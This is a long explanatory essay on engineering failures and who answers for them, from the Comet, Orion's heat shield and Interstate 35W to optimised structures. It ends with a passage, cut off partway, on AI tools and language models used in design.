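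The 3,000 g test came from a standard for another kind of part. Engineers had devised it to check the fine wires inside transistors, and later extended it to hybrid circuits, which combine several components in one package. The force on a component is its mass times its acceleration. A gold wire 2 mm long and 0.025 mm thick weighs about 0.02 milligrams, so at 3,000 g it pulls on its joints with a force equal to the weight of about 0.06 grams. For a 10-gram magnetic core, the force equals the weight of 30 kilograms. SAC-D's converters had large magnetic components attached to a brittle ceramic base, and the mission did not require a test at 3,000 g.

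Leitner states in one presentation that this overtesting severely shortened the converters' lives, but in the other calls it only the "most likely explanation" for their early wear. The cautious wording is better supported, because all the converters in orbit had gone through the same test, so there was no untested group to compare them with, and nobody could retrieve the failed ones. A long ground test of screened and unscreened spares would give much stronger evidence.

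Leitner has long experience of such failures, and his account is more credible because it blames his own organisation. But he also argues that screening parts does not improve a mission's reliability in general ("You cannot screen-in reliability, but you can certainly screen it out"), so he may have been quicker than others to blame the screening.

If he is right, the converters were designed and built without the defect, and the 3,000 g acceptance test introduced it. The passing result then became evidence that the parts were sound. The test probably made the flight converters less durable than untested ones, the opposite of what happened with the Comet, where proof loads made a test cabin more durable than the fleet. Responsibility would lie with whoever required the test, so an investigator who looked only for the maker's mistakes would have blamed the wrong organisation.

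### Why Orion's heat shield cracked

Artemis I, an uncrewed flight of NASA's Orion capsule around the Moon, returned to Earth in December 2022. Engineers found that charred material had broken off the heat shield in more than 100 places, according to *NASA's Readiness for the Artemis II Crewed Mission to Lunar Orbit* (NASA Office of Inspector General, 2024). The inside of the capsule had stayed cool, but the Office of Inspector General warned that similar damage could expose a future crew to the heat of re-entry. It also warned that the debris had been large enough to disable a parachute if it had hit one.

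The shield consists of blocks of Avcoat, a resin that contains silica fibres. Avcoat protects the capsule by burning away slowly. As it heats up, the resin breaks down into gas and leaves a layer of char. The gas has to escape through the char. If it moves slowly through the pores, the pressure needed to drive it out is approximately

$$\Delta p = \frac{\mu\,q\,L}{k},$$

where *q* is the flow of gas through each unit of area, μ is the viscosity of the gas, *L* is the thickness of the layer and *k* is its permeability, a measure of how easily gas passes through. More heat produces more gas, but it may also open more pores. If a hotter test produces four times as much gas but makes the char 100 times as permeable, the pressure is only a twenty-fifth as high. These numbers are illustrative.

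Orion returned by a "skip" entry, in which it dipped into the upper atmosphere, rose again and then descended for good. In December 2024 NASA gave the following explanation for the damage:

1. During the first dip, the shield heated up and its outer layer began to char.
2. Between the dips, the heating rate fell, but heat already in the Avcoat continued to spread inwards. The material kept producing gas, while permeable char formed more slowly.
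3. The gas could not escape fast enough. Pressure built up until the Avcoat cracked, and pieces of char broke away.

NASA had tested the skip entry on the ground before the flight, but at much higher heating rates than the flight produced. The extra heating allowed permeable char to form as expected and let the gas out, so the samples wore away smoothly and the failure did not occur in the tests.

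The evidence for this explanation is good. Some areas of the Artemis I shield were already permeable before launch, and none of these cracked. Engineers also tested a block that was half permeable and half non-permeable, and the results supported the same cause. They ran 121 heating tests after the flight. By May 2024 they had reproduced the loss of char but not the exact behaviour of the shield in flight, according to the NASA Office of Inspector General. They later improved the arc jet, which blows electrically heated gas over a sample, and could then match the measured conditions more closely. An independent team led by former flight director Paul Hill reviewed the work for three months and agreed with NASA about the cause.

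### Whether to fly the same material with a crew

The shield for Artemis II, the program's first flight with astronauts, was already on its capsule, and it was even less permeable. Krishna (2026) reports in *Artemis II's last test* that NASA had reduced the permeability to make an acceptance check easier, the test of the bond between the shield and the capsule. Technicians finished bonding the blocks in July 2020, more than two years before Artemis I returned, when NASA did not yet understand the importance of permeability.

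NASA kept the shield because replacing it would have caused a long delay. Engineers instead shortened the maximum distance Orion could fly between entering the atmosphere and landing, which reduced the time the Avcoat would spend in the temperature range where the problem had occurred. The inspector general had warned in 2024 that a new trajectory might make the char loss worse or introduce new problems.

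Charles Camarda, a former astronaut and heat-shield engineer, reviewed the investigation in January 2026 and still opposed the flight. He argued that NASA did not truly understand the cause because it had no validated model that combined all the physics. He wanted more outside researchers to examine the work. Live Science's *Artemis II heat shield aced its blistering reentry, ghostly underwater photo reveals* quotes him comparing the decision to "playing Russian roulette" with the crew's lives.

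Danny Olivas, another former astronaut, took part in the same review and agreed that the physics was incomplete, but he was satisfied by NASA's worst-case analysis. In that analysis, an entire block of Avcoat came off and heat penetrated further, but the carbon-fibre structure behind the shield held and the crew survived. NASA also let Olivas commission independent tests.

Olivas and Camarda disagreed mainly about how much understanding a safe decision requires. Olivas's position is reasonable, since engineers do not need to predict every crack if they can show that the crew would survive much worse damage. Its weakness is that it depends on which worst case they choose. Showing that the crew would survive the loss of one block does not show that they would survive the loss of several neighbouring blocks, or debris hitting a parachute. The complete model Camarda demanded would reduce that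 uncertainty, although engineers would still need flight data to validate it.

### Nine spots against 103

Artemis II returned safely in April 2026. In October, NASA reported that engineers had found nine spots of char loss on its heat shield, compared with 103 on Artemis I's.

This strongly supports NASA's explanation of the cause. The agency predicted before the flight that the new trajectory would reduce the damage but might not eliminate it. The Artemis II shield was also less permeable, which by NASA's account should have made cracking more likely. The effect of the new trajectory was therefore probably larger than the difference between the two counts.

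The result is much weaker evidence about the overall risk to a crew. Even if the two flights had been identical, two safe returns would demonstrate a reliability of only about 32% at 90% confidence. Camarda's comparison, taken literally, also gives a five-in-six chance of surviving a single turn, and his claim that NASA lacks a complete model could be true whether or not this crew came home. The flight does not show how the same shield would perform on the Artemis I trajectory, or on an unplanned one that kept it longer in the harmful temperature range. NASA published the count of spots while engineers were still cutting samples from the shield, and the count does not measure how deep the spots are.

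NASA has made the Artemis III heat shield more uniform and more permeable, but that mission is due to fly in low Earth orbit, in 2027. A capsule returning from the Moon travels about 40% faster than one returning from the International Space Station, so it has nearly twice as much energy to lose per kilogram. A good result from Artemis III would therefore be limited evidence of how the shield would perform on a return from the Moon, which NASA plans for Artemis IV in 2028.

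### When a harsher test is less searching

Within limits, a wider temperature range tests solder more severely because fatigue damage increases with strain, so engineers can treat a severe test as covering milder conditions too. They could not do this with Avcoat, because moderate heating left gas trapped in the material, while intense heating opened the pores and let the gas escape. A harsh test may also leave out the conditions that cause damage. Before Artemis I, NASA concentrated its acoustic tests for the mobile launch tower on frequencies above 150 Hz and recorded nothing below 20 Hz. It relied mainly on Space Shuttle data for the low frequencies. The NASA Office of Inspector General reported that vibration between 6 and 8 Hz at launch shook open the electrical cabinets and let in corrosive exhaust.

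The same difficulty applies to Starship, since a stronger vibration test helps only if it reproduces the vibration that occurs in flight. A severe test also risks leaving damage in flight hardware, as with SAC-D's converters.

A harsher test is therefore not always more likely to expose a defect. For Orion, tests at several heating rates, including mild ones, would have been gentler than those NASA ran and more likely to expose the flaw. The arc jet could not yet reproduce flight conditions accurately, but even an approximate test at lower heat might have produced the first cracks before the flight.

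## Who answers for a design that fails decades later

After Artemis I, NASA had Orion's damaged heat shield, and its engineers could repeat their tests until the results matched what happened in flight. When a 40-year-old bridge fails, investigators have the broken steel, but they often don't have the designer's calculations or anyone who remembers making them. To attribute a failure to a designer, investigators have to establish the physical cause, the decision that led to it and the designer's state of mind, and the evidence for each lasts for a different length of time.

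| What investigators want to establish | Main evidence | What time does to it |
|---|---|---|
| Physical cause | Fracture surfaces, position of the wreckage, tests of similar parts | Rust and rough handling can spoil a fracture, but some cracks keep their history for decades |
| Responsible decision | Drawings, calculations, contracts, records of checks | Firms merge, close or throw away old files |
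| State of mind | Notes, letters, testimony | Witnesses forget or die, and private notes disappear first |

### Working back to the first fracture

Investigators usually begin by looking for the part that broke first, because its failure may have overloaded the parts around it. They record where each piece came to rest, fit the pieces together and follow the marks along the broken edges. A fast tear in a metal plate often leaves V-shaped ridges that point back to where it began. If one crack runs into another and stops there, the other crack was already open. At the origin, curved bands on a smooth surface suggest fatigue, while a rough surface with stretched edges suggests a single overload. They then calculate whether the expected loads could have broken the part. If possible, they also reproduce the failure, as the engineers at Farnborough did with a Comet cabin.

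Finding the cause of a failure depends on recovering the wreckage. By the end of August 1954, searchers had recovered 70% of the Comet lost near Elba, according to Aerossurance, and the court of inquiry could name fatigue as the cause. For the aircraft lost near Naples, the court concluded only that the same cause was at least possible, according to the minister's statement to Parliament (Hansard, 1955). The inquiry into the earlier loss near Calcutta had blamed a storm, but it also recommended analyzing the wreckage more thoroughly to determine which part failed first, according to the FAA.

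### The Falcon 9 strut, 2015

Even when investigators fully reconstruct a failure and agree on which part broke, they can still disagree about whose decision was at fault. On 28 June 2015 a Falcon 9 carrying cargo to the International Space Station broke up a little over two minutes after launch. SpaceX concluded that a strut holding down a bottle of helium had broken inside the upper stage's oxygen tank, and that the escaping helium had burst the tank. It said the strut had failed at about a fifth of its certified load, most probably because of a defect in the material. The company then tested thousands of similar struts and found a few that broke far below their rating.

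NASA's independent review team, whose summary became public in 2018, agreed that a fitting at the end of the strut could have broken, but considered a material defect only one of several credible causes, along with damage and incorrect installation. It also found that SpaceX had made a design error by choosing an industrial-grade steel casting instead of an aerospace-grade part for a critical location exposed to very low temperatures. The company had not tested the part adequately for those conditions and had disregarded the manufacturer's advice to allow a safety factor of four.

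SpaceX's explanation is about why one fitting broke, and NASA's is mainly about why the rocket depended on it, so both could be right. Even if the supplier delivered a defective casting, SpaceX had decided to use such parts without screening them properly. NASA's criticism is stronger because it holds however the fitting broke. SpaceX also had an obvious reason to prefer blaming a supplier's defect over its own mistake. NASA was a customer with its own interests, but it does not always blame the company that bought the part. A year later, it blamed the Taurus XL losses on a supplier's falsified certificates.

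The design was only a few years old, and the engineers who chose the strut were presumably still available to explain why. The disagreement persisted anyway, partly because the broken fitting had fallen into the Atlantic and some telemetry from the last moments was missing.

### The Comet and the practice of the day

The court that investigated the Comet could question the people who had designed it. It found that de Havilland had followed what was then regarded as good engineering practice. Given what engineers knew at the time, the court did not blame the firm for making little use of strain gauges, or for sharing the Air Registration Board's belief that a cabin that passed a static test would be safe from fatigue. According to the Ministry of Transport and Civil Aviation, de Havilland had also recognised that no laboratory test fully reproduces service conditions, and that engineers must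 review the results using calculation and experience.

This standard judges designers by what a competent engineer would have done at the time. A designer who did less is to blame even if the design later turns out to be sound, but not for a mistake that any competent engineer would have made. The standard protects designers from being judged in hindsight. Its weakness is that it can excuse a whole profession for a shared mistake, so the people harmed may find that nobody was at fault.

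The manufacturers also helped set the practice by which the court judged them. The Air Registration Board wrote the detailed airworthiness requirements, and four of its 18 members represented aircraft constructors. The board had approved de Havilland to certify its own compliance with those requirements. However, the board also had four members representing airlines and four representing insurers, who had good reasons to want safe aircraft, so these arrangements do not show that it was lenient.

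The finding on blame did not settle who would pay. When a member of Parliament pressed the minister about the cost of the Comets that could no longer carry passengers, the minister called it "purely a commercial matter between the builders and the operators".

### Laws that end liability before a defect appears

The Comet's defect destroyed an aircraft less than two years after passenger service began. If a building fails after 30 years, however, the law may bar a claim before a court considers whether the designer met the standard of the day. A statute of limitations usually gives an injured person a set period to sue after the injury or its discovery. A statute of repose ends liability a fixed time after completion, even if no one has found the defect.

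The Minnesota Supreme Court's *In re* (2011), a ruling on the Interstate 35W collapse, recounts an earlier case that shows how strict a time limit on construction claims can be. A contractor completed a house in July 1993. Its owners sued over damp and mould in May 2003, two months before the state's ten-year limit ran out. The contractor wanted its subcontractors to share the cost, but the law allowed that claim only once the contractor had paid or lost the case. By then the ten years were over, so it was too late to claim.

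*Suppose Repose Were Indisposed* (O'Connor, 2014) collects the reasons courts have given for these laws. Witnesses die or forget, records disappear, and a court may judge old work by newer standards. Utah's Supreme Court also pointed to the cost of insuring against old claims and storing old records. It cited a study in which 99.6% of claims against architects and builders for design defects came within ten years.

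That figure covers defects of every kind, and most of them probably appear early. A ten-year limit affects slow defects very differently. If a design is so bad that half of all units will fail within a 50-year service life, the Weibull distribution gives the share of those failures that would happen before the limit expires.

| Limit after completion | β = 0.5 (falling rate) | β = 1 (constant rate) | β = 3 (rising rate) |
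|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 53% | 26% | 1% |
| 15 years | 63% | 38% | 4% |
| 30 years | 83% | 68% | 28% |

If damage accumulates, as in fatigue, a ten-year limit on lawsuits would exclude about 99% of the failures. An owner may still be able to sue in time if someone finds the defect before it causes a failure, but that person would need a reason to look for it.

Courts justify statutes of repose by the loss of evidence over time, but the statutes may also speed up that loss. A firm that no longer faces lawsuits after 10 years has little reason to keep its calculations for 40.

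### Interstate 35W, a claim revived after 26 years

Builders substantially completed the Interstate 35W bridge in 1967. Minnesota already had a ten-year statute of repose, but the state's Supreme Court struck it down in 1977 because it protected designers and builders but excluded owners and material suppliers without good reason. In 1980 the legislature passed a new version that barred claims 15 years after substantial completion. Claims over the bridge's design therefore expired in 1982, 25 years before the collapse.

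In 2008 the legislature created a compensation scheme that paid about $36.6 million to 179 survivors and relatives. The same law allowed the state to recover the money from anyone who had contributed to the collapse, "notwithstanding any statutory or common law to the contrary". Minnesota used it against Jacobs Engineering, which had acquired the designer's successor in 1999. "My client never touched the bridge," the company's lawyer said, as quoted in MPR News' *Design firm says it should be free of 35W bridge claim* (2011).

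The Minnesota Supreme Court agreed with Jacobs that an expired statute of repose creates a constitutionally protected property right. But it held that the legislature could override that right with a law rationally related to a legitimate purpose, and that compensating the victims of a catastrophe was such a purpose. The court acknowledged that reviving the claim might be economically unfair.

On the same day, the court rejected a claim by URS against Jacobs, the designer's successor. URS, the engineering firm that had evaluated the bridge before it fell, relied on a general 2007 amendment, but the court found no clear statement in it that expired claims should revive. The state could still pursue Jacobs over the thin gusset plates.

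O'Connor, who represented Jacobs and so has an interest in the outcome, argues that the revival contradicts long-standing decisions of the US Supreme Court. The Minnesota court itself listed four states whose courts treat an expired statute of repose as a protected right, and the Kansas court had said that a legislature cannot revive such a claim. The US Supreme Court turned down Jacobs's appeal without comment, according to MPR News' *Supreme Court won't block suit in I-35W bridge collapse* (2012), which left the legal question open. MPR News' *Court rulings on I-35W bridge rattle builders* (2012) describes alarm among construction lawyers outside the case that a legislature might now reopen liability for other old projects after a disaster.

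Little evidence would have been available at a trial. By O'Connor's account, the thickness of the plates at the U10 and L11 joints came from a single detail in a set of hundreds of drawings. The surviving drawing is a copy that nobody can authenticate or confirm as the final design, and nobody alive remembers anything about it. It is also unclear whether the detail was drawn by the firm's engineers or by the state's, and a few old letters suggest that the state insisted on the type of steel.

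This is a lawyer's case for his client, and it leaves out the fact that the designer certified the final plans in March 1965. A firm that certifies plans takes responsibility for them, including any details that someone else drew. The certificate is good evidence of who was answerable, but not of who made the mistake or why.

Jacobs, the successor of the firm that designed the I-35W bridge, settled for $8.9 million and admitted no wrongdoing, according to MPR News' *Minn. settles last case in I-35W bridge disaster* (2012). CBS News' *Minnesota settles last 35W bridge collapse case* reports that URS, which had evaluated the bridge, paid $5 million to the state, without admitting liability to it, and more than $52 million to survivors and families of the dead. URS paid over six times as much as Jacobs, but the amounts are a poor measure of blame because URS had worked on the bridge recently,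 had no statute of repose to protect it and faced possible punitive damages. The parties settled, so no court decided whether the design had been negligent.

### Britain's thirty-year limit

Britain's Defective Premises Act 1972 requires developers and engineers to build dwellings properly. The Building Safety Act 2022 extended the time limit for existing claims under the 1972 Act from six years to 30, even if those claims had already expired. The extension excludes claims that the parties had settled or a court had decided, and cases in which reopening a claim would breach the defendant's human rights. Parliament passed the 2022 Act after a fire at Grenfell Tower in London killed 72 people in June 2017, mainly because of unsafe cladding, and inspections found serious defects in many other residential towers.

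The UK Supreme Court's *URS Corporation Ltd v BDW Trading Ltd* (2025) concerns the developer BDW, which found structural design defects in two sets of high-rise buildings in late 2019. URS Corporation Ltd, which shares its name with the American firm in the Minneapolis case, had supplied the designs. BDW sued URS in March 2020 for the cost of repairs. It repaired the buildings in 2020 and 2021, although it no longer owned them, no resident had made a claim, and any claim would have been out of time.

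URS argued that BDW could not recover the money because it had chosen to spend it. In May 2025 all seven judges rejected this argument. They found no general rule that bars a claimant from recovering the cost of voluntary repairs, and doubted that these repairs were voluntary, since residents might otherwise have been injured or killed. They also held that the 30-year limit covers a developer's claims against the designer if those claims depend on the 1972 Act. Otherwise a homeowner could sue the developer over an old defect while the engineer responsible for it could not be held liable, much as the Minnesota contractor's subcontractors could not be.

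The judges decided preliminary questions, partly on assumed facts. They left for trial the questions of whether the design defects legally caused BDW's loss and whether the repairs were reasonable.

Thirty years is a long time to allow for bringing a lawsuit, but most structures last longer. For both the Interstate 35W bridge and Champlain Towers South, a thirty-year limit counted from completion would have expired ten years before the collapse. The British limit covers only dwellings, so it would not help the owner of a bridge.

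### The Morandi bridge trial

The Morandi bridge, a motorway viaduct in Genoa, was 51 years old when it collapsed on 14 August 2018, killing 43 people. Its designer, Riccardo Morandi, had died in 1989. After four years of investigation, prosecutors brought 57 people to trial, including engineers, transport ministry officials and managers of the motorway operator Autostrade per l'Italia.

Corrosion had weakened the Morandi Bridge's stays, and the fatal failure was at pier 9. The defence blamed the original construction, citing a void in the stay that had encouraged corrosion. Court-appointed experts had also pointed to the void. Libero Quotidiano's *Ponte Morandi, la sentenza* reports that the defendants called it hidden and impossible to detect, but the prosecutors said proper checks would have found it. The prosecutors also accused the operator of faking or skipping inspections and doing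 almost no maintenance while its revenue kept growing.

On 16 July 2026 the court convicted 32 defendants and sentenced them to between 23 months and 12 years, according to DW (2026). Giovanni Castellucci, the operator's former chief executive, received the longest sentence, though prosecutors had asked for 18 and a half years. Radio Senise Centrale's *Processo Ponte Morandi, condanna a 12 anni per Castellucci* (2026) reports that the court also gave five years to the former head of the ministry's oversight of motorway concessions. The text of the verdict, in Telenord's *Ponte Morandi, Castellucci condannato a 12 anni*, lists convictions for causing the collapse and the deaths through negligence, not intent.

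The verdict is not final, and Castellucci plans to appeal. He had told the court that he felt "responsible" for the bridge's maintenance "but not guilty" (LaPresse, 2025). Defendants can appeal at least twice (The Nightly, *Former Atlantia CEO Giovanni Castellucci jailed for 12 years*). The judges have until 12 January 2027 to publish their reasons (l'Adige, *Ponte Morandi, a gennaio 2027 il deposito delle motivazioni della sentenza*).

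Those reasons should show how the judges treated the void. The defence and the prosecution could both be partly right, because a flaw from the 1960s may have started the corrosion and a competent inspection may still have found it in time. The convictions suggest that, at least for these 32 people, the judges rejected the claim that nobody could have known. As a structure ages, responsibility tends to move from its designers to its maintainers, partly because the maintainers are still alive and partly because they had later chances to act.

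Il Sole 24 Ore reports that the statute of limitations had already ended the case against one Genoa defendant on certain counts of forging a public document. Proof of forgery might have shown what that defendant knew, which a negligence conviction does not have to establish.

### Error or intent

A court can find negligence without knowing what people were thinking, by comparing what they did with what competent people would have done. Investigators need evidence about the person to establish intent, and a design flaw provides very little.

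Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability in the light of evidence, shows why. Let *I* mean that a designer planted flaws on purpose, *H* that the designer was honest, and *F* that investigators have found a certain flaw. Then

$$\frac{P(I \mid F)}{P(H \mid F)} = \frac{P(I)}{P(H)} \times \frac{P(F \mid I)}{P(F \mid H)}.$$

The first ratio on the right is the prior odds, the odds of intent before considering the flaw. The second is the likelihood ratio, which measures how much more likely the flaw is given intent than given honest work.

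Suppose, using invented numbers, that one designer in 1,000 deliberately plants flaws, so the prior odds are 1 to 999, and that a particular flaw is five times more likely in a design by someone who plants flaws than in one by someone who doesn't. Finding the flaw changes the odds to 5 to 999, a probability of about 0.5%. Finding three such flaws multiplies the prior odds by 5 × 5 × 5, or 125, and raises the probability to about 11%. That is far too low for a civil court, which normally requires a claim to be more likely than not, and the criminal standard is higher. Five flaws would raise the probability to about 76%.

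The multiplication is valid only if the flaws are independent, meaning that for either kind of designer, one flaw does not make another more or less likely. But honest mistakes often share a cause. Design software may contain the wrong strength for a steel, one supplier may sell the same bad part to several projects, or an engineer may habitually leave out a load.

Treating related flaws as independent can greatly overstate the probability of sabotage. On the Interstate 35W bridge, eight joints had gusset plates about half as thick as they should have been. If an investigator counted these as eight independent flaws, each five times as likely under sabotage as under error, the invented prior odds of 1 to 999 would rise to a 99.7% probability of sabotage. But if one drawing detail set the thickness for all eight joints, as O'Connor's account suggests, there was only one mistake to count, and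 the probability is about 0.5%. Counting the failed converters on the SAC-D satellite separately would be equally misleading, because they had all gone through the same test.

Partial dependence between flaws also weakens the evidence considerably. Suppose all three mistakes come from the same software, so an honest designer who makes the first has a 90% chance of making the second, and then a 90% chance of making the third. A saboteur would certainly include all three. Each additional flaw then multiplies the odds of sabotage by only about 1.1, and three flaws give a probability of about 0.6% instead of 11%. An investigator therefore has to look for a common cause before counting flaws.

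The likelihood ratio of five may be too high. A careful saboteur would choose flaws that honest designers often make, which would bring the ratio close to one, and then even a long list of independent flaws would be almost no evidence of sabotage. Investigators who expect sabotage will also search harder and find more mistakes, which can inflate the count. In system tests of 224 spacecraft between 1973 and 1999, design problems caused an average of about 26 recorded discrepancies per craft, so a long list of errors is normal even in honest work.

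A document can be much stronger evidence than another flaw. Suppose investigators find that someone altered a calculation to hide a weak part, and that such an alteration is 1,000 times more likely if the flaw was intentional than if the work was honest. With the same prior odds, the document raises the probability of intent to about 50%, more than four independent flaws would. Whoever altered the calculation may have been hiding an embarrassing mistake rather than a planned failure, so the ratio depends on who changed it, when, and what else that person knew.

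## Optimised and AI-produced designs, 1972–2026

An honest engineer can also make a structure dangerous by trying to improve it. Optimising a design means searching for the version that does best on a chosen measure, often the lowest weight, while meeting a set of requirements. This removes any strength not needed to meet those requirements, including some that may have protected the structure against things its designers had not thought of.

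### Two ways to buckle at the same load

In 1972 the British engineer J. M. T. Thompson argued that optimising a structure can make it unstable. The argument is easiest to see with buckling, in which a compressed part suddenly bends sideways. A thin-walled square tube standing on end can buckle in two ways: the whole tube can bow, or its walls can wrinkle. If the tube has width *b* and its cross-section contains an area *A* of metal, the two buckling loads vary as

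$$P_{\text{bow}} \propto A\,b^2, \qquad P_{\text{wall}} \propto \frac{A^3}{b^4}.$$

Making a tube 10% wider with the same amount of metal makes its walls thinner. The tube can carry 21% more load before it bows, but its walls wrinkle at a load 32% lower. On paper, the tube is strongest when the two loads are equal, because any other width lowers one of them.

A real tube is never perfectly straight, so under load it bends a little, which further compresses the wall on the inside of the bend. If that wall was already close to wrinkling, it wrinkles early and loses stiffness, so the tube bends further and compresses the wall even more. *Mode Interaction in Structures* describes an early analysis of a similar column, in which neither kind of buckling was dangerous alone, but together they made the column sensitive to imperfections at certain ratios of the two buckling loads.

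In theories of this effect, the loss of strength often grows roughly as the square root of the imperfection's size, so better workmanship helps less than a builder might expect. If a 2 mm bow reduces the buckling load by 40%, for example, a 0.5 mm bow still reduces it by about 20%.

In the early 1980s, Stroud calculated in *Optimization of Composite Structures* how much a slight bow can weaken optimised stiffened panels like those in aircraft. A computer program at NASA's Langley Research Center found the lightest panels that would carry a given load. The best aluminium panel could buckle in four patterns at exactly the design load, and in several more within 1% of it. A bow of 0.3% of the panel's length, about 2.3 mm, could reduce the buckling load of such panels by 45%.

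The program optimised another of Stroud's panels, made of carbon fibre, for one load at one temperature. The resulting design had a fibre angle at which the skin carried almost no load at that temperature, so the skin could be only 0.1 mm thick. The skin went into compression once the panel was 13 °C above the design temperature. The buckling load then dropped steeply, and at 18 °C above the design temperature it was only 20% of the design load. A test 10 °C beyond the predicted extreme, the margin Goddard recommends for qualification, would have stopped before the drop.

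These are calculated buckling loads, and a panel with a buckled skin may still carry more load before it collapses. Physical tests support the mechanism. In *Experiments on interactive buckling in optimized stiffened panels*, Butler, Lillico and colleagues compressed five aluminium panels that they had designed with an optimisation program. All five showed significant interaction between buckling patterns at final failure.

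Thompson's argument is compatible with optimising, because an optimised panel may still be stronger than an ordinary one of the same weight, even after its imperfections have weakened it. The danger is that the designer relies on the strength calculated for a perfect panel. Stroud's remedy was to include imperfections and other load conditions in the search.

Liu, Xiao and Cirak (2025), in *Bayesian buckling load optimisation for structures with geometric uncertainties*, show that reducing scatter in the buckling load can also lower its average. They simulated a dome many times with random errors in its shape, and searched for a design with a high average buckling load and little scatter. Their design had 51% less scatter than the dome with the highest average, but its average was 35% lower. If a builder judges each dome by the load three standard deviations below its average, the steadier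 dome is better only if the other's standard deviation was more than about 23% of its average. Giving less weight to scatter might have produced a better compromise.

### Highly optimized tolerance

In 1999 the physicist Jean Carlson and the control engineer John Doyle described a similar trade-off between efficiency and surprise, which they called highly optimized tolerance. Carlson and Doyle, in *Highly Optimized Tolerance*, use a model forest on a square grid. Each square is either empty or has a tree. A spark lands somewhere, and if it hits a tree, the fire spreads to every tree connected to it. The yield is the average share of the grid still covered by living trees afterwards:

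$$Y = \rho - \langle f \rangle,$$

where ρ is the share planted and ⟨*f*⟩ is the average share burnt.

When a forester plants trees at random, the yield falls above a critical density because most trees then form one connected mass. A forester who knows where sparks usually land can get a much higher yield by leaving rows of empty squares as firebreaks. On a 32-by-32 grid, Carlson and Doyle obtained yields above 0.9 by adding one tree at a time wherever it helped most.

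The best forest designs put many firebreaks where sparks are common and few where they are rare. Suppose a forest of 1,000 trees has ten plots of 10 trees in a corner that receives 99% of sparks, and one plot of 900 trees elsewhere. The average spark burns about 19 trees. If sparks become equally likely to hit any tree, the average rises to 811. A single tree planted by mistake in a firebreak can also let a fire through, whereas one more tree in a random forest makes hardly any difference.

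The model is very simple, and Carlson and Doyle stress that it does not realistically represent any specific system. But it shows that good performance against expected disturbances is weak evidence of good performance against unexpected ones. They suggest planting somewhat fewer trees than the optimum as a safety margin.

### How topology optimisation works

Topology optimisation is a method for deciding where a part should have material and where it should have holes. In its common form, it proceeds as follows:

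1. The engineer draws the space the part may occupy, marks where it is supported and where the loads act, and sets the amount of material.
2. The computer divides the space into small elements and gives each a density ρ between 0 (empty) and 1 (solid).
3. It sets the stiffness of each element to ρ³ times that of the solid material. An element at half density then uses half the material but has only an eighth of the stiffness, so the search tends towards elements that are either solid or empty.
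4. It calculates how far the part bends under the loads, and how much each element contributes to its stiffness.
5. It moves material from the elements that contribute least to those that contribute most, and repeats the calculation until the shape stops changing.
6. The engineer smooths the result into a shape that a workshop can make.

Deng and Suresh (2022), in *Topology Optimization under Thermo-Elastic Buckling*, name this way of penalising partial densities as one of the popular methods. In a thesis, Manickarajah describes a simpler related method that slowly removes inefficient material or shifts it from the strongest part of the structure to the weakest.

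Optimisation usually aims to make a part as stiff as possible for its weight. Chu's thesis on stiffened panels adds buckling and stress as criteria. If an engineer leaves out a criterion, the computer may remove the material needed to meet it. *Difficulties in truss topology optimization with stress, local buckling and system stability* describes a truss that was optimised with limits on stress and the buckling of individual bars, but was unstable as a whole. The optimisation had removed a horizontal bar that held a joint in place but carried no load when the joint was exactly where the drawing put it.

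A shape optimised for stiffness can have a short fatigue life for a similar reason. Stiffness depends on the whole part, but a fatigue crack starts at the worst point. Suppose a sharp inner corner makes up 0.1% of a part's volume and has three times the usual stress. The corner stores nine times as much energy per unit of volume, but this is still less than 1% of the part's total energy, so removing the corner would hardly change the stiffness. But with a stress–life exponent of 5, the metal at the corner lasts only 1/243 as long as the rest.

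Corrosion is especially harmful to the thin members these searches often produce. If rust removes half a millimetre from each side, a 10 mm wall loses a tenth of its thickness, while a 2 mm wall loses half. The search doesn't reserve room for an inspector's hand or camera unless the engineer specifies it. It also won't keep a spare load path, like the one the Silver Bridge lacked, because a member needed only after another has broken counts as wasted weight.

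Even when designers include a load, they may specify the wrong size for it. *Level-set topology optimization considering nonlinear thermoelasticity (2019)* compares four simulated layouts, each optimised for a different amount of compression. The layout optimised for the smallest amount was a solid beam. Each layout performed best at the amount it was optimised for.

### Adding a fatigue limit

Engineers can include fatigue in the search by combining the stress–life curve with Miner's rule. If element *e* meets $n_i$ cycles of stress amplitude $S_{e,i}$, the requirement is

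$$\sum_i \frac{n_i\,S_{e,i}^{\,m}}{C} \le 1 \quad \text{for every element } e,$$

where *C* and *m* are the constants of the stress–life curve. A model with a million elements therefore has a million fatigue limits instead of one limit on weight.

Engineers often combine these limits into a single quantity that approximates the worst one, to keep the calculation manageable. A close approximation makes the search unstable, because a small change of shape can move the worst point elsewhere, while a looser one may waste material or miss a hot spot. The computer may also find high stresses in nearly empty elements, whose material will not exist in the finished part. Deng and Suresh describe how density methods can similarly show false buckling patterns in nearly empty regions.

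A longer life may also need more material. With an exponent of 5, a bar in simple tension needs a 58% larger cross-section to last ten times as long. If the problem is a sharp corner, rounding it may extend the life as much with much less added material.

The result is only as accurate as the load and material data used. A search that used de Havilland's averaged stress near the Comet's windows would have overestimated the fatigue life at the rivet holes. The formula also leaves out corrosion, so engineers must add an allowance for it or use data from tests in the expected service environment.

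### What AI design systems have built

At NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center, the engineer Ryan McClelland uses commercial software to design brackets and supports that he calls "evolved structures". An engineer specifies the loads and where the part must attach, and an algorithm generates the shape. Engineers then check the part with their usual analysis software, and workshops have machined some of these parts in metal. Fatigue is a limited problem for many satellite brackets because the worst vibration lasts only for the launch. The same bracket on an aircraft or a bridge would need a much longer fatigue life.

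LEAP 71, a company in Dubai, uses software to generate rocket engine designs from rules and physical formulas that its engineers have encoded. In June 2024 it fired a 3D-printed copper engine designed this way. A successful firing is much better evidence that the cooling and combustion work than a simulation is. But the walls of a rocket engine heat and cool each time it runs, and a short firing does not show how many starts they will survive.

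AI can also shorten the search for materials. Grosser (2025) reports in *The Intelligent Workflow* that software found a battery electrolyte for General Motors that still worked at −90 °C, and that finding, making and testing it took less than three months. That is enough time to test performance in the cold, but not to observe directly how a battery ages over ten years.

### Language models as rocket designers

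Researchers have mostly tested language models on design tasks in simulation. In *LLMs for Engineering*, Simonds (2025) asked models to design small rockets by choosing a motor, materials, dimensions and parachutes. One task was to reach an altitude of 10,000 feet, and another was to land near a target more than 5.6 km away. A flight simulator and a stress calculation produced a score out of 100. The models received their earlier results and could revise their designs.

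Simonds also trained a small model, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5, by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for answers that score well. For comparison, one person with several years of experience in university rocket competitions attempted the same tasks.

| Designer | Best score, altitude | Best score, landing |
|---|---|---|
| Best general-purpose model | About 76 | 72 |
| Human competitor | 77 | 92 |
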